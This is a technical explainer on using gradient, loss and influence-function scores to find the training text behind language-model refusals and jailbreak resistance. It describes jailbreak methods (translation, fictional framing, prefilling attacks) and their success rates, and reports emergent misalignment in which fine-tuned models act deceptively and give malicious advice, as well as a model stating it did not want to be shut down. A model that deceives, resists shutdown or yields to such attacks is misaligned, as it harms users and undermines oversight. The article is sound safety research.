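# Using token-level gradient statistics to find the training text behind refusal and jailbreak resistance

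## What it means for training text to be responsible for a refusal

Training data attribution is the study of how specific training data affects what a machine-learning model does. Safety researchers use it to look for text that led a language model to refuse harmful requests, or that later made it less likely to refuse them. They often rank the candidates by statistics computed from gradients, which guide how the model is adjusted during training. They may rank whole documents or single words.

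A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each position in a text. The loss at a position is high if the model gave a low probability to the token that actually follows. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable in that context. Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text and produces a model that continues documents but does not reliably answer people. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a pretrained model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals.

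Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns such a model into an assistant by training it on example prompts with responses. The loss is the same as before, except that developers usually compute it only on the response tokens, so that the model learns to write answers rather than imitate questions. The model learns refusals the same way it learns other answers. If it has seen many harmful requests followed by "I can't help with that", it will give those words a high probability when it receives a similar request. Many developers then add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

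### Refusals, jailbreaks and the puzzle of harmless data

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked a small chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instructions on how to rob a bank. It replied, "I can't fulfill that request." They then fine-tuned it briefly on one of two datasets, neither of which contains anything in favour of robbing banks, and asked again. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the model's reply opened with a plan for the robbery, starting with research into the bank's security. After the same amount of training on arithmetic word problems, the model still refused.

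Refusal can weaken after fine-tuning on benign data, meaning data with no harmful content, so a person who reads the data may find nothing to object to. Automatic filters can miss the problem too. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) points out that toxicity filters and language models that rate text for safety look at what an example contains, but the damage may lie in what the example does to the model. Refusal can also weaken at stages other than SFT. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, reports that preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were part of a fictional story.

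Cao and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 models they fine-tuned, including models that complied with most of the harmful ones. The step from this internal distinction to a refusal had weakened.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a harmful answer from a model that would refuse the plain request. The attacker may reword the request, wrap it in a story, translate it, or append a string of characters found by computer search. Researchers report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. They use the same measure for plain requests with no attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call whatever decides which answers count as harmful the judge,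 which can be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model.

The choice of judge can affect the ASR more than any other factor. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and gave them to three models. The ASR was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged the responses using a written rubric. For one of the models, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English. The number of attempts matters too, since an attack that works once in a hundred tries has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ninety. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that many published comparisons of ASRs do not support the claims based on them. A difference between two models is much more informative when it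 comes from one study, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts, than when it comes from two papers.

### Resemblance, push and responsibility

People who call a training example responsible for a refusal may mean that it resembles a refusal, that it pushes the model towards refusing, or that the model would refuse less without it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

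Resemblance is the easiest to check. A training example where the assistant declines to explain lock-picking resembles a refusal to explain bank robbery. A keyword search, a comparison of internal representations or a language model reading the data would probably find the example.

The gradient of a token's loss has one entry per parameter, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in that parameter. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A large gradient means the token pushes the parameters strongly, but whether it pushes them towards refusal depends on how the direction of the push compares with the direction that makes refusals more probable. For example, an unusual proper name in a cooking recipe might produce a very large gradient that is unrelated to refusal. Reddy and colleagues used gradients because a gradient describes the update that an example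 would cause, whatever the example looks like.

In practice, ranking training text by resemblance gives different results from ranking it by push. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or word overlap. Agreement between these families was low overall and varied by task, but it was stable across models. The disagreement doesn't establish which family is right, because none of the rankings is a ground truth for checking the others.

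In the sense that matters to someone who wants a safer model, text is responsible for a behaviour if altering the text before training would change the behaviour. This is also the classical definition of influence. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, starts from the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between a model trained on all the data and a model trained on all but one example. It treats many of the methods that need less compute as estimates of that difference.

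A training example can push a model strongly toward refusing without being responsible for the refusal. If a thousand other examples have the same effect, deleting one will hardly matter, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. The push also occurs at one point in training, and later examples may undo it. Or the model may have learned the behaviour at an earlier stage. Text that resembles the behaviour may not be responsible for it either. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the markers for bold type from an Olmo model's SFT data and retrained it, but the share of its answers that used bold did not fall. They suspect that the model had learned to use bold before SFT began.

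The definition leaves open what "altering" means, and the answer can differ from one alteration to the next, so it makes little sense to call a text responsible without specifying the alteration. A developer can delete an example, count it twice, or keep the prompt and rewrite the response. The standard influence score predicts the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. Deletion is a much bigger change, and rewriting replaces the example's original contribution to training with a new one. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) picked examples by influence score and found weak, inconsistent effects when they deleted or upweighted them, but strong effects when they rewrote the responses.

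In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the benign examples that weaken refusal by fine-tuning a model only on a small selected set. This kind of experiment can show that the set is enough to weaken refusal, but not that removing the set from the full data would preserve it, because the remaining examples might do the same harm more slowly.

### The retraining test

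The direct way to establish that training text is responsible for a behaviour is to remove the text and train again. Rosser and Lee's procedure is typical. They scored each of about 25,000 SFT examples for its contribution to a behaviour, removed the highest-scoring tenth, trained the same starting model on the rest, and asked the retrained model a fixed set of 100 questions. They then repeated the training and questions with an equal number of examples removed at random.

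The random removal is essential because removing data changes a model even when the data is chosen at random. In another experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture makes a model give bad answers well outside finance. Removing half the mixture at random left the proportions almost unchanged, yet the rate of misaligned answers dropped from 18.72% to 13.94%. A scoring method that produced the same drop would have done no better than random selection. When text is rewritten instead of removed, the control has to be a rewrite too, as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, because new refusals would probably make a model refuse more wherever they were placed.

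Beating random choice is only weak evidence that gradients are useful for selecting examples. Gradients take a lot of compute, and if a language model that simply reads the examples picks a set that works as well, the gradients have added no information. A useful retraining test therefore also compares them with selection methods that need less compute.

The other difficulty is that training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which researchers fix with a number called a seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with three seeds, the share of harmful requests that the models complied with differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that runs of one recipe also differ in which prompts get through. In its tests on three base models, swapping the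 safety data used in SFT changed the pattern of vulnerable prompts more than a new run did, which is some evidence that the data matters. But comparing one retrained model with one control proves very little. Luo and colleagues keep the order of the training data fixed across runs, which removes one source of noise.

Researchers use scores because retraining without each example in turn is impractical. Tulu 3, a widely used SFT dataset, has 939,343 examples, so leaving out each one would take 939,344 training runs, even without repeating runs to average out chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that halving the uncertainty in such an estimate takes about four times as many runs. Researchers therefore check scores on groups of examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common checks. One compares the scores' predictions with the outputs of models retrained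 on random subsets of the data. The other involves no retraining and tests whether examples already known to support a fact or an output rank near the top. Scores can pass this second check and still fail to predict the effect of deleting examples.

### Training tokens and prompt tokens

Gradients can also be used to score each word of the prompt given to a trained model. These scores are easy to confuse with scores on training text because both assign a number to each word. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the scoring of run-time input feature attribution and the scoring of training examples data attribution, and shows that the methods share much of their mathematics.

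In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) used the gradient of a model's output with respect to the numerical representation of each prompt token to see whether the decision to refuse depended on the background of a request or on the question itself. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. One of their examples is the harmless question of how to kill a Python process, which models often refuse because of the word "kill". Prompt attribution can show that the refusal depends on that word. Finding the training text that made the model refuse because of it requires gradients with respect to the parameters, computed on the training data.

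One reason to score single training tokens is that averaging over a document can dilute their signal. Attribution methods usually score a document by the gradient of its average token loss. If five tokens in a 500-token response carry the relevant behaviour, they make up one hundredth of the terms in that average, and the rest may outweigh them. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports this effect in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own responses. The gradient of a whole response did not locate the behaviour under study, but the gradient of the one trigger token pointed towards it in all three runs, with a cosine between 0.114 and 0.295, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. This alignment is modest and comes from a setting with a single known trigger, so the result is promising but does not yet establish a reliable method.

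Refusal looks like a good candidate for token-level analysis, since the first few words of a response often settle whether it is a refusal. He et al. computed their gradients on the first ten response tokens for that reason. Token-level analysis is also useful in practice because a long document may contain one objectionable sentence and much that the model should learn, and discarding the whole document removes both.

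A developer can alter the training text at a single token in two ways. One is to drop the loss at that position, so that the model no longer learns to produce the token but is still given it as context for what follows. The other is to delete or replace the token, which changes the context of every later prediction in the example. A token might be responsible for a refusal under one change but not the other.

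### Four outcomes that do not move together

Studies of training data and safety have measured at least four outcomes: refusal of plain harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, low toxicity, and the absence of emergent misalignment. A text that improves one outcome may have no effect on another, or may make it worse.

A model that refuses plain requests may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues, using rubric-based scoring, found that Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answer to any of 50 plain requests but answered 30% of them harmfully when they were placed inside a multi-layered science-fiction story. A low ASR can also come from a model that refuses too much. Wu and colleagues tested models on harmful questions in innocent settings and on harmless questions in alarming ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered about 18% of the harmful questions and refused about 65% of the harmless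 ones, while Gemma-3-12B-IT answered roughly 69% of the harmful questions and refused roughly 18% of the harmless ones. Anyone who removes training text to lower the ASR should also check how the model responds to harmless requests.

Training a model to write less toxic (abusive or offensive) language can make refusal harder to train. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on less toxic text made models less toxic, but also harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. A model may need some exposure to toxic text to recognise what it should decline. In that paper's own experiments, which removed selected tokens to limit a model's capabilities, the filtered models responded better to refusal training than an unfiltered one, so the trade-off is not universal.

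Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. In the best-known case, which Reddy and colleagues summarise, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on insecure code that users had asked for in an educational setting did not have this effect. Because the harmful behaviour appears in answers to ordinary questions, a test made up of harmful requests could miss it.

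The evidence is spread unevenly over the four. He et al. measured compliance with plain harmful requests. Reddy et al. built their filtered dataset to resist an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt. Luo et al. mainly studied how models decline unanswerable questions, and tested refusal as an extension. Rosser and Lee tested refusal on an ordinary SFT mixture, but they tested emergent misalignment on a mixture in which they had planted the harmful half themselves, which made the harmful text much easier to find. The toxicity results come from filtering text by its content, so they don't show whether gradient scores would select the same text.

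## How loss, gradient norm and influence are computed for each token

The simplest score for a training token is its loss. At each position, the model produces a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the training token has probability p, its loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.01 for p = 0.99, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01.

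### Loss and gradient norm

The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 for the training token and a 0 for every other token. Its entry for the training token is therefore p − 1, and its entry for any other token is that token's predicted probability. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the training token's logit and lowers the others, especially those of the tokens with the highest predicted probabilities.

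The length of this vector, which is the gradient norm at the logits, depends almost entirely on p. Its square is (1 − p)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the other tokens. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the sum of their squares is at most (1 − p)², when one token holds all of the remaining probability, and is close to zero when thousands of tokens share it. The gradient norm therefore lies between 1 − p and √2(1 − p). Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) derive both bounds in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, with a tiny correction to the lower one for vocabulary size.

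Loss and gradient norm are nearly the same measurement for tokens that the model finds easy. They differ more for surprising tokens, because the norm has an upper limit and the loss does not. A token with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, and a token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, but both have norms between 0.99 and 1.42. For any two tokens with probabilities below about 0.29, ranking by norm can reverse their order by loss, depending on how the model spreads the rest of its probability.

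Neither the loss nor the gradient norm distinguishes a refusal from a compliant answer. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a model assigns probability 0.45 to "I" (the start of "I can't help with that"), 0.45 to "Sure" and 0.10 to "The". If the training response begins with "I", the loss is 0.80 and the logit gradient is (−0.55, 0.45, 0.10), with a norm of 0.72. If it begins with "Sure", the loss and norm are the same, but the gradient is (0.45, −0.55, 0.10). The cosine between the two gradients is −0.94, so they push the logits in nearly opposite directions.

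### What the parameter gradient adds

Training updates the model's parameters, so the training software multiplies the logit gradient by the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each parameter, to get the parameter gradient. The Jacobian depends on the whole context, so two tokens with identical logit gradients can produce different parameter gradients. For example, learning to say "I" after a request for a bomb recipe changes the parameters differently from learning to say "I" after a question about favourite colours.

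*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) works out the gradient for the first token of a refusal. In the model's last layer, the gradient is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities, minus the output vector of the refusal token. If every refusal in a dataset starts with the same word, all their gradients contain the same vector, whatever the requests were about. The effect of a parameter update on the model's internal activations depends on the Jacobian again, so the raw gradient alone is not enough to calculate it.

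The size of the parameter gradient still tends to follow p. *ProFit* (2026), a paper on choosing which SFT tokens to train on, obtains a lower bound on this size by multiplying 1 − p by the smallest factor by which the Jacobian can scale a vector. Yang and colleagues similarly bound the gradient at every layer from below and above, using the smallest and largest factors of all the later layers. These bounds can be very loose. If each of 30 layers could scale a gradient by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the upper bound would be more than 400 times the lower one.

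Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning and sorted its tokens into four groups by probability. The gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. When they updated the model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the resulting changes closely matched those from a full update. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 even changed more in this experiment than when the researchers trained on those tokens alone. So, at least in this setting, a large norm identifies the tokens that dominate an update, but it measures little more than how surprising those tokens are.

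### Gradient alignment

To find out whether a token pushes towards refusal, researchers need to compare its gradient with a second one, the gradient of the behaviour. They start from a measure of the behaviour that varies smoothly with the parameters, because a count of refusals has no useful gradient. Luo and colleagues used the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in chosen responses to 300 questions. For refusal, the equivalent is the average log-probability of the tokens in refusals to a set of harmful requests. The behaviour gradient, written b below, points in the direction in which this measure rises fastest.

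Let g be the gradient of a token's loss. A plain training step on that token changes the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a small step, the behaviour measure changes by approximately the dot product of b with that change. Leaving out η gives the first score that has a direction:

**gradient alignment = −b · g**

A positive value predicts that a step on the token strengthens refusal, and a negative value predicts that it weakens refusal.

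Pruthi, Liu and colleagues built a method called TracIn on this one-step calculation in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). In its ideal form, TracIn follows a training run and, each time the run uses a training example, credits that example with the resulting fall in loss on a test example. If the run uses one example at a time, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. Following every step is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues compute the dot product at a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, multiply each result by the learning rate and add them up. Their formula has no minus sign because they compare two losses, but the meaning is the same, since a fall in the loss on a refusal is a rise in its log-probability.

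On a 240,000-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. This supports the approximation for single steps in a network this small, but it doesn't show that the sum over checkpoints predicts the effect of removing the example and retraining.

TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using its recent gradients. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, therefore replaces g with the update Adam would make. Adam's running averages depend on earlier training, so it first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the data to obtain realistic values.

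LESS also replaces the dot product with the cosine, because the dot product strongly favoured short responses and the models trained on its selections performed markedly worse. LESS averages an example's loss over its response tokens, and the average of many token gradients tends to have a small norm. Dividing by the norms removes the advantage this gives short responses. The problem is likely to matter for safety data, where a refusal is often one sentence and a helpful answer several paragraphs, so an uncorrected score could select refusals simply because they are short. However, the cosine ignores the size of the gradient, so an example that barely changes the model can score as highly as one that changes it a lot.

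### Influence scores

Gradient alignment measures the effect of one training step at a time and doesn't account for later training on the rest of the data. If training on a token changes the model in a way that raises the loss on many other examples, training on those examples will push the model back. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, account for this through the curvature of the loss.

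The derivation starts from a model that has reached a minimum of its average training loss, where the gradient is zero. Give one token's loss a small extra weight, ε. The minimum moves to a new point, where the gradient of the average loss exactly cancels the extra term, εg. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. So HΔ = −εg, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g. Taking the dot product with b and dividing by ε gives the effect on the behaviour per unit of extra weight:

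**influence score = −b · H⁻¹g**

Here g is the token's push and b is the direction that strengthens refusal. H⁻¹ shrinks the push in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other data tightly constrain the parameters there, and enlarges it in directions where the loss is nearly flat. As with alignment, a positive score predicts that giving the token more weight strengthens refusal. Setting ε to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, corresponds to adding a second copy of the text, and setting it to −1/N corresponds to removing the text, so the formula predicts equal and opposite effects for these two changes.

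Large networks rarely satisfy the starting assumption, because developers stop training before the model reaches a minimum. Many directions also have no curvature, so H may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a constant called damping to the curvature in every direction. Experiments must then test whether the resulting scores predict the effect of retraining. If the damping is much larger than the curvature, every direction gets the same correction and the ranking becomes that of plain gradient alignment.

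### Splitting an example's score among its tokens

The loss of a training example is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. The behaviour gradient and the Hessian are the same for every token, so an example's alignment is exactly the sum of its tokens' alignments, and the same holds for its influence score. If the training loss averages over tokens instead, each term is divided by the number of tokens.

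Norms and cosines do not add up in this way. Two tokens can have large gradients that cancel completely. Adam's update does not split exactly into per-token parts either, because it depends on the squares of the gradients.

A model with two parameters shows how far the scores can disagree. Its behaviour gradient is (1, 0.2), so refusal depends mainly on the first parameter. The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.25 for the second, with no interaction between them. A small change to the first parameter from its trained value therefore raises the loss on the rest of the data sixteen times as much as an equal change to the second. The example uses one training document with four tokens.

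| Token | Loss gradient | Norm | Alignment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| t2 | (0, −3) | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| t3 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | −0.4 | 0.275 |
| t4 | (4, 0) | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Whole document | (2.5, −3.5) | 4.30 | −1.8 | 2.175 |

For t3, the dot product with the behaviour gradient is 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.4, so its alignment is −0.4. The influence score divides each of the two products by the corresponding curvature before adding them, which gives 0.5/4 − 0.1/0.25 = −0.275, and then reverses the sign to get 0.275. The token therefore weakens refusal according to its alignment but strengthens it according to its influence score.

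Token t4 has the largest gradient norm, but it weakens refusal the most, so choosing the token with the largest norm would misidentify the source of the model's refusals. Token t2 has the highest influence score because almost nothing else in the data constrains the parameter it acts on. Its alignment is weak because that parameter matters less for refusal.

The document's alignment of −1.8 suggests that removing it would strengthen refusal, while its influence score of 2.175 suggests that this would weaken refusal. Token t4 is harmful by both scores, so a developer could follow either one and drop the loss on that token alone. The document's influence score also depends on the damping. Adding 1 to both curvatures reduces it to 0.06, and adding 2 makes it −0.11. In a real model, researchers choose the damping, and that choice can change the sign of a document's influence score when its token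 scores nearly cancel.

### Tokens that the model has already learned

A trained model assigns high probability to text it has learned, so its gradients on that text are small. If it gives a probability of 0.999 to "can't" in a refusal, the logit gradient for that token is about a thousandth of what it was when the probability was near zero. A score computed from the finished model can therefore be close to zero for a token that had a large effect on the model earlier in training.

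*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* proposes computing gradients from the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the usual loss. The usual gradient equals this new gradient multiplied by 1 − p, so both point in the same direction, but the new one isn't scaled down when the model is confident. The paper tested the change on models fine-tuned to learn invented facts, where each fact had 50 supporting documents among many others. With plain gradient dot products and the usual loss, only about 1% of the right documents ranked near the top. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, and switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%. Making both changes raised it to 100%.

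These are invented facts with one-token answers, and a refusal is a more diffuse target, so the gain may not carry over in full. The factor 1 − p is also part of the update a token would produce if training continued from the finished model. Without this factor, a log-odds score no longer predicts the next step and may be better read as a guide to which tokens mattered earlier. An earlier checkpoint can serve a similar purpose. Pruthi and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of training matched their step-by-step calculation better than the final one, because gradients are small by the end.

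The behaviour gradient has the same weakness because it also combines the gradients of individual tokens. *GAW-PO* (2026), a preference-training method that weights tokens by their gradient alignment, sums the gradients of a preferred response to get its reference direction. According to the paper, a few low-probability tokens would dominate this sum, so every alignment score would depend largely on the most surprising words of the response. In a refusal, those are probably the opening words, since the rest is easy to predict from them. To even out the contributions, *GAW-PO* divides each token's gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This makes the logit gradients equal in size, but the parameter gradients can still differ.

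### Contrastive scores

When a behaviour gradient is computed from harmful text alone, tokens that have nothing to do with harm also get high influence scores. Harmful sentences contain commas and the word "the", so any training text that improves the model's general command of English will make those sentences slightly more probable. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *IF-Guide* when they used influence scores to look for the sources of toxic language. The highest-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation.

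They solve this by building two behaviour gradients, one from toxic completions and one from non-toxic completions, and subtracting the second from the first. A token's score is then its influence on toxic text minus its influence on safe text, so a comma that makes both kinds of text more probable by the same amount scores zero. The subtraction adds almost no computation because it happens once, before the comparison with the training data. The same approach works for refusal, by subtracting the gradient for refusing harmful requests from the gradient for complying with them.

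Because the measure is now a harmful behaviour, a positive score marks text that makes the model less safe. However, the score is a difference, so it can be positive even when a token makes harmful text less likely. For example, a token that lowers the log-probability of harmful text by 1 and of safe text by 3 gets a score of +2. Looking at the two changes separately would reveal such cases.

Anyone who reimplements the method should also check the sign. Coalson and colleagues include the minus sign in the standard influence formula but omit it from the later formulas for toxic and token-level scores, although they still define the behaviour by its log-probability. As written, those later formulas would rank highest the tokens that most reduce toxicity.

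### Tokens as predictions and as context

The token scores described so far estimate the effect of removing the loss at a position while keeping the token in the text. They don't include the token's effect as context for later predictions.

The omission is most serious for prompts. SFT usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, so each prompt token scores zero, even though the prompt determines what the model learns from the response. Training on "I can't help with that" teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests if the response follows a question about making poison, but to be unhelpful if it follows a question about making soup. Swapping one prompt for the other would change the gradient of every response token, but the prompt tokens would still score zero.

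Grosse and colleagues mostly split the gradient differently, by the position at which the parameters are applied. A language model applies the same parameters at every position, so the gradient of the whole example is also the sum of the contributions from each position. Within a layer, each contribution is the product of an activation, which carries information from earlier tokens, and a gradient flowing back from the layers above, which carries information from later losses. A prompt token can have a nonzero score under this split because the losses on the response send gradients back through the prompt. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also uses this split and repeats the warning of Grosse and colleagues that it does not give the effect of deleting a token.

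Coloured maps of these scores are easy to misread because the highlighted token is the one before the token that the model is learning to predict. For example, if "President George Washington" matters because the model learns to predict "George", the highlight falls on "President". A punctuation mark can also get a high score if the model gathers information about the sentence there. Grosse and colleagues found the signs of individual token scores hard to interpret, and used the maps mainly to see which part of a passage mattered. Selecting single tokens by the sign of their scores may therefore be unreliable.

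They also tried scoring each token separately as a prediction and as context. For the prediction score, they considered removing the token's loss, which gives the same split as at the start of this discussion. For the context score, they considered setting the token's input embedding to zero, but did not find this fully satisfactory. One test used a 52-billion-parameter model and the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen." In the training passage with the most influence on that sentence, the map by position highlighted "of", which comes just before "hydrogen". The prediction score was highest for "hydrogen", and the context score was highest for "water". For a refusal, the corresponding result would be a high prediction score on "can't" and a high context score on the dangerous part of the request.

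### Making the computation affordable

Xia and colleagues decided against scoring single tokens because computing a separate gradient for each one would take an extremely large amount of computation. Grosse and colleagues describe a way to get prediction scores without these gradients. The expression −b · H⁻¹g is also the rate at which the token's log-probability rises when the parameters move in the direction H⁻¹b. The scores can therefore be estimated by moving the parameters a very small distance in that direction, running the model on the training text before and after the move, and dividing each token's change in log-probability by the distance. Two runs of the model score all the tokens in a document, with no gradients for the training text. A token scores highly if moving the model slightly towards refusal makes it better at predicting that token.

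The remaining difficulty is H⁻¹. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It works in three steps:

1. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller curvature matrix per layer.
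2. Within a layer, it treats the incoming activations and the gradients at the layer's output as independent. Two small matrices, one for each, can then stand in for the large one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with two matrices of about 17 million entries each.
3. It finds the main directions of the two small matrices and measures how much the model's gradients actually vary along each combination of them, which corrects part of the error from the second step.

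Researchers fit EK-FAC once per model and apply its inverse once per behaviour. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC as accurate as older iterative methods and at least ten times faster. They applied it only to the layers that process each position separately, and treated the attention layers, which move information between positions, as fixed. If refusal training works partly by changing the attention layers, their scores miss that effect.

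Even with EK-FAC, a search that compares gradients must compute one for every training example, which for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation per behaviour by compressing the behaviour gradients, so that hundreds of them fitted in memory and shared a single pass over the training text. Coalson and colleagues report that without such savings, scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

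Random projection makes training gradients small enough to store and reuse. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix, which produces a much shorter list of numbers while approximately preserving the dot products between gradients. Xia and colleagues first use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so each gradient has less than 2% as many numbers as the full 7-billion-parameter model. They then project each gradient down to 8,192 numbers. For a new target behaviour, they only have to compute its gradients and search the stored ones.

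Grosse and colleagues doubted that short projections would work for influence scores. Dividing by the curvature makes most directions about equally important, so a small set of directions may not capture the result. Later evidence from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) partly supports them. In tests on GPT-2 small that compared the scores with models retrained on subsets of the data, larger projections were clearly more accurate.

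Li and colleagues' method, LoRIF, makes large projections practical by storing the projected gradients in compressed form. The projected gradient of a layer is a table of numbers, and LoRIF approximates it as the product of one column and one row, or as the sum of a few such products. A table of 128 by 128 has 16,384 entries, while one column and one row together have 256. LoRIF also keeps curvature estimates only for the directions with the most curvature and uses just the damping term for the rest. If it keeps none, the influence score becomes a plain dot product. In a test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoRIF took 7 seconds, while an earlier projection method took 211, nearly all of it spent loading stored gradients. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million SFT examples. LoRIF sums the gradient over each example's tokens before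 storing it, so token scores cannot be recovered from the stored data. It could still produce a shortlist of examples for the two-run method to score token by token.

Computing the scores with a smaller proxy model saves the most time. Coalson and colleagues cut their computation from 145 hours to 7.5 by using a 160-million-parameter proxy and faster arithmetic, and they report that small proxies worked about as well as large ones for reducing toxicity. Xia and colleagues also used small models to choose training data for larger ones, with the aim of improving reasoning and knowledge.

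A small proxy model may be less reliable for refusal, because it could rank training text highly for sharing words with a refusal and miss text that affects refusal in the larger model through its meaning. Grosse and colleagues looked for the text behind an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the statement. In the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. For a request about making paperclips, one of the smaller model's most influential passages was just the word "paper" repeated.

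## Measurements of gradient size by token position during safety training and fine-tuning

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, drew attention to the first few tokens of a response. They fine-tuned a chat model that initially refused almost every harmful request and recorded the loss and gradient norm at each token position in the training responses. Both were largest on the first few tokens, and the model's refusal rate fell sharply within a few training steps. Later work often treats those tokens as the place where models learn and lose safety.

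### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it has changed a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its responses. To test for this, they compared chat models with the pretrained base models they were built from. They gave both models a harmful request followed by the beginning of a harmful answer, and computed the KL divergence between their next-token predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

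Even a base model can look safe if its responses start with a few words of refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Starting its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered this rate to 2.1%, probably because the model had learned in pretraining how such sentences continue. Safety training can therefore lower the rate just by making such openings likely. The chat version began its responses to 96.1% of the same instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

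In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's response. When the first five tokens came from a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

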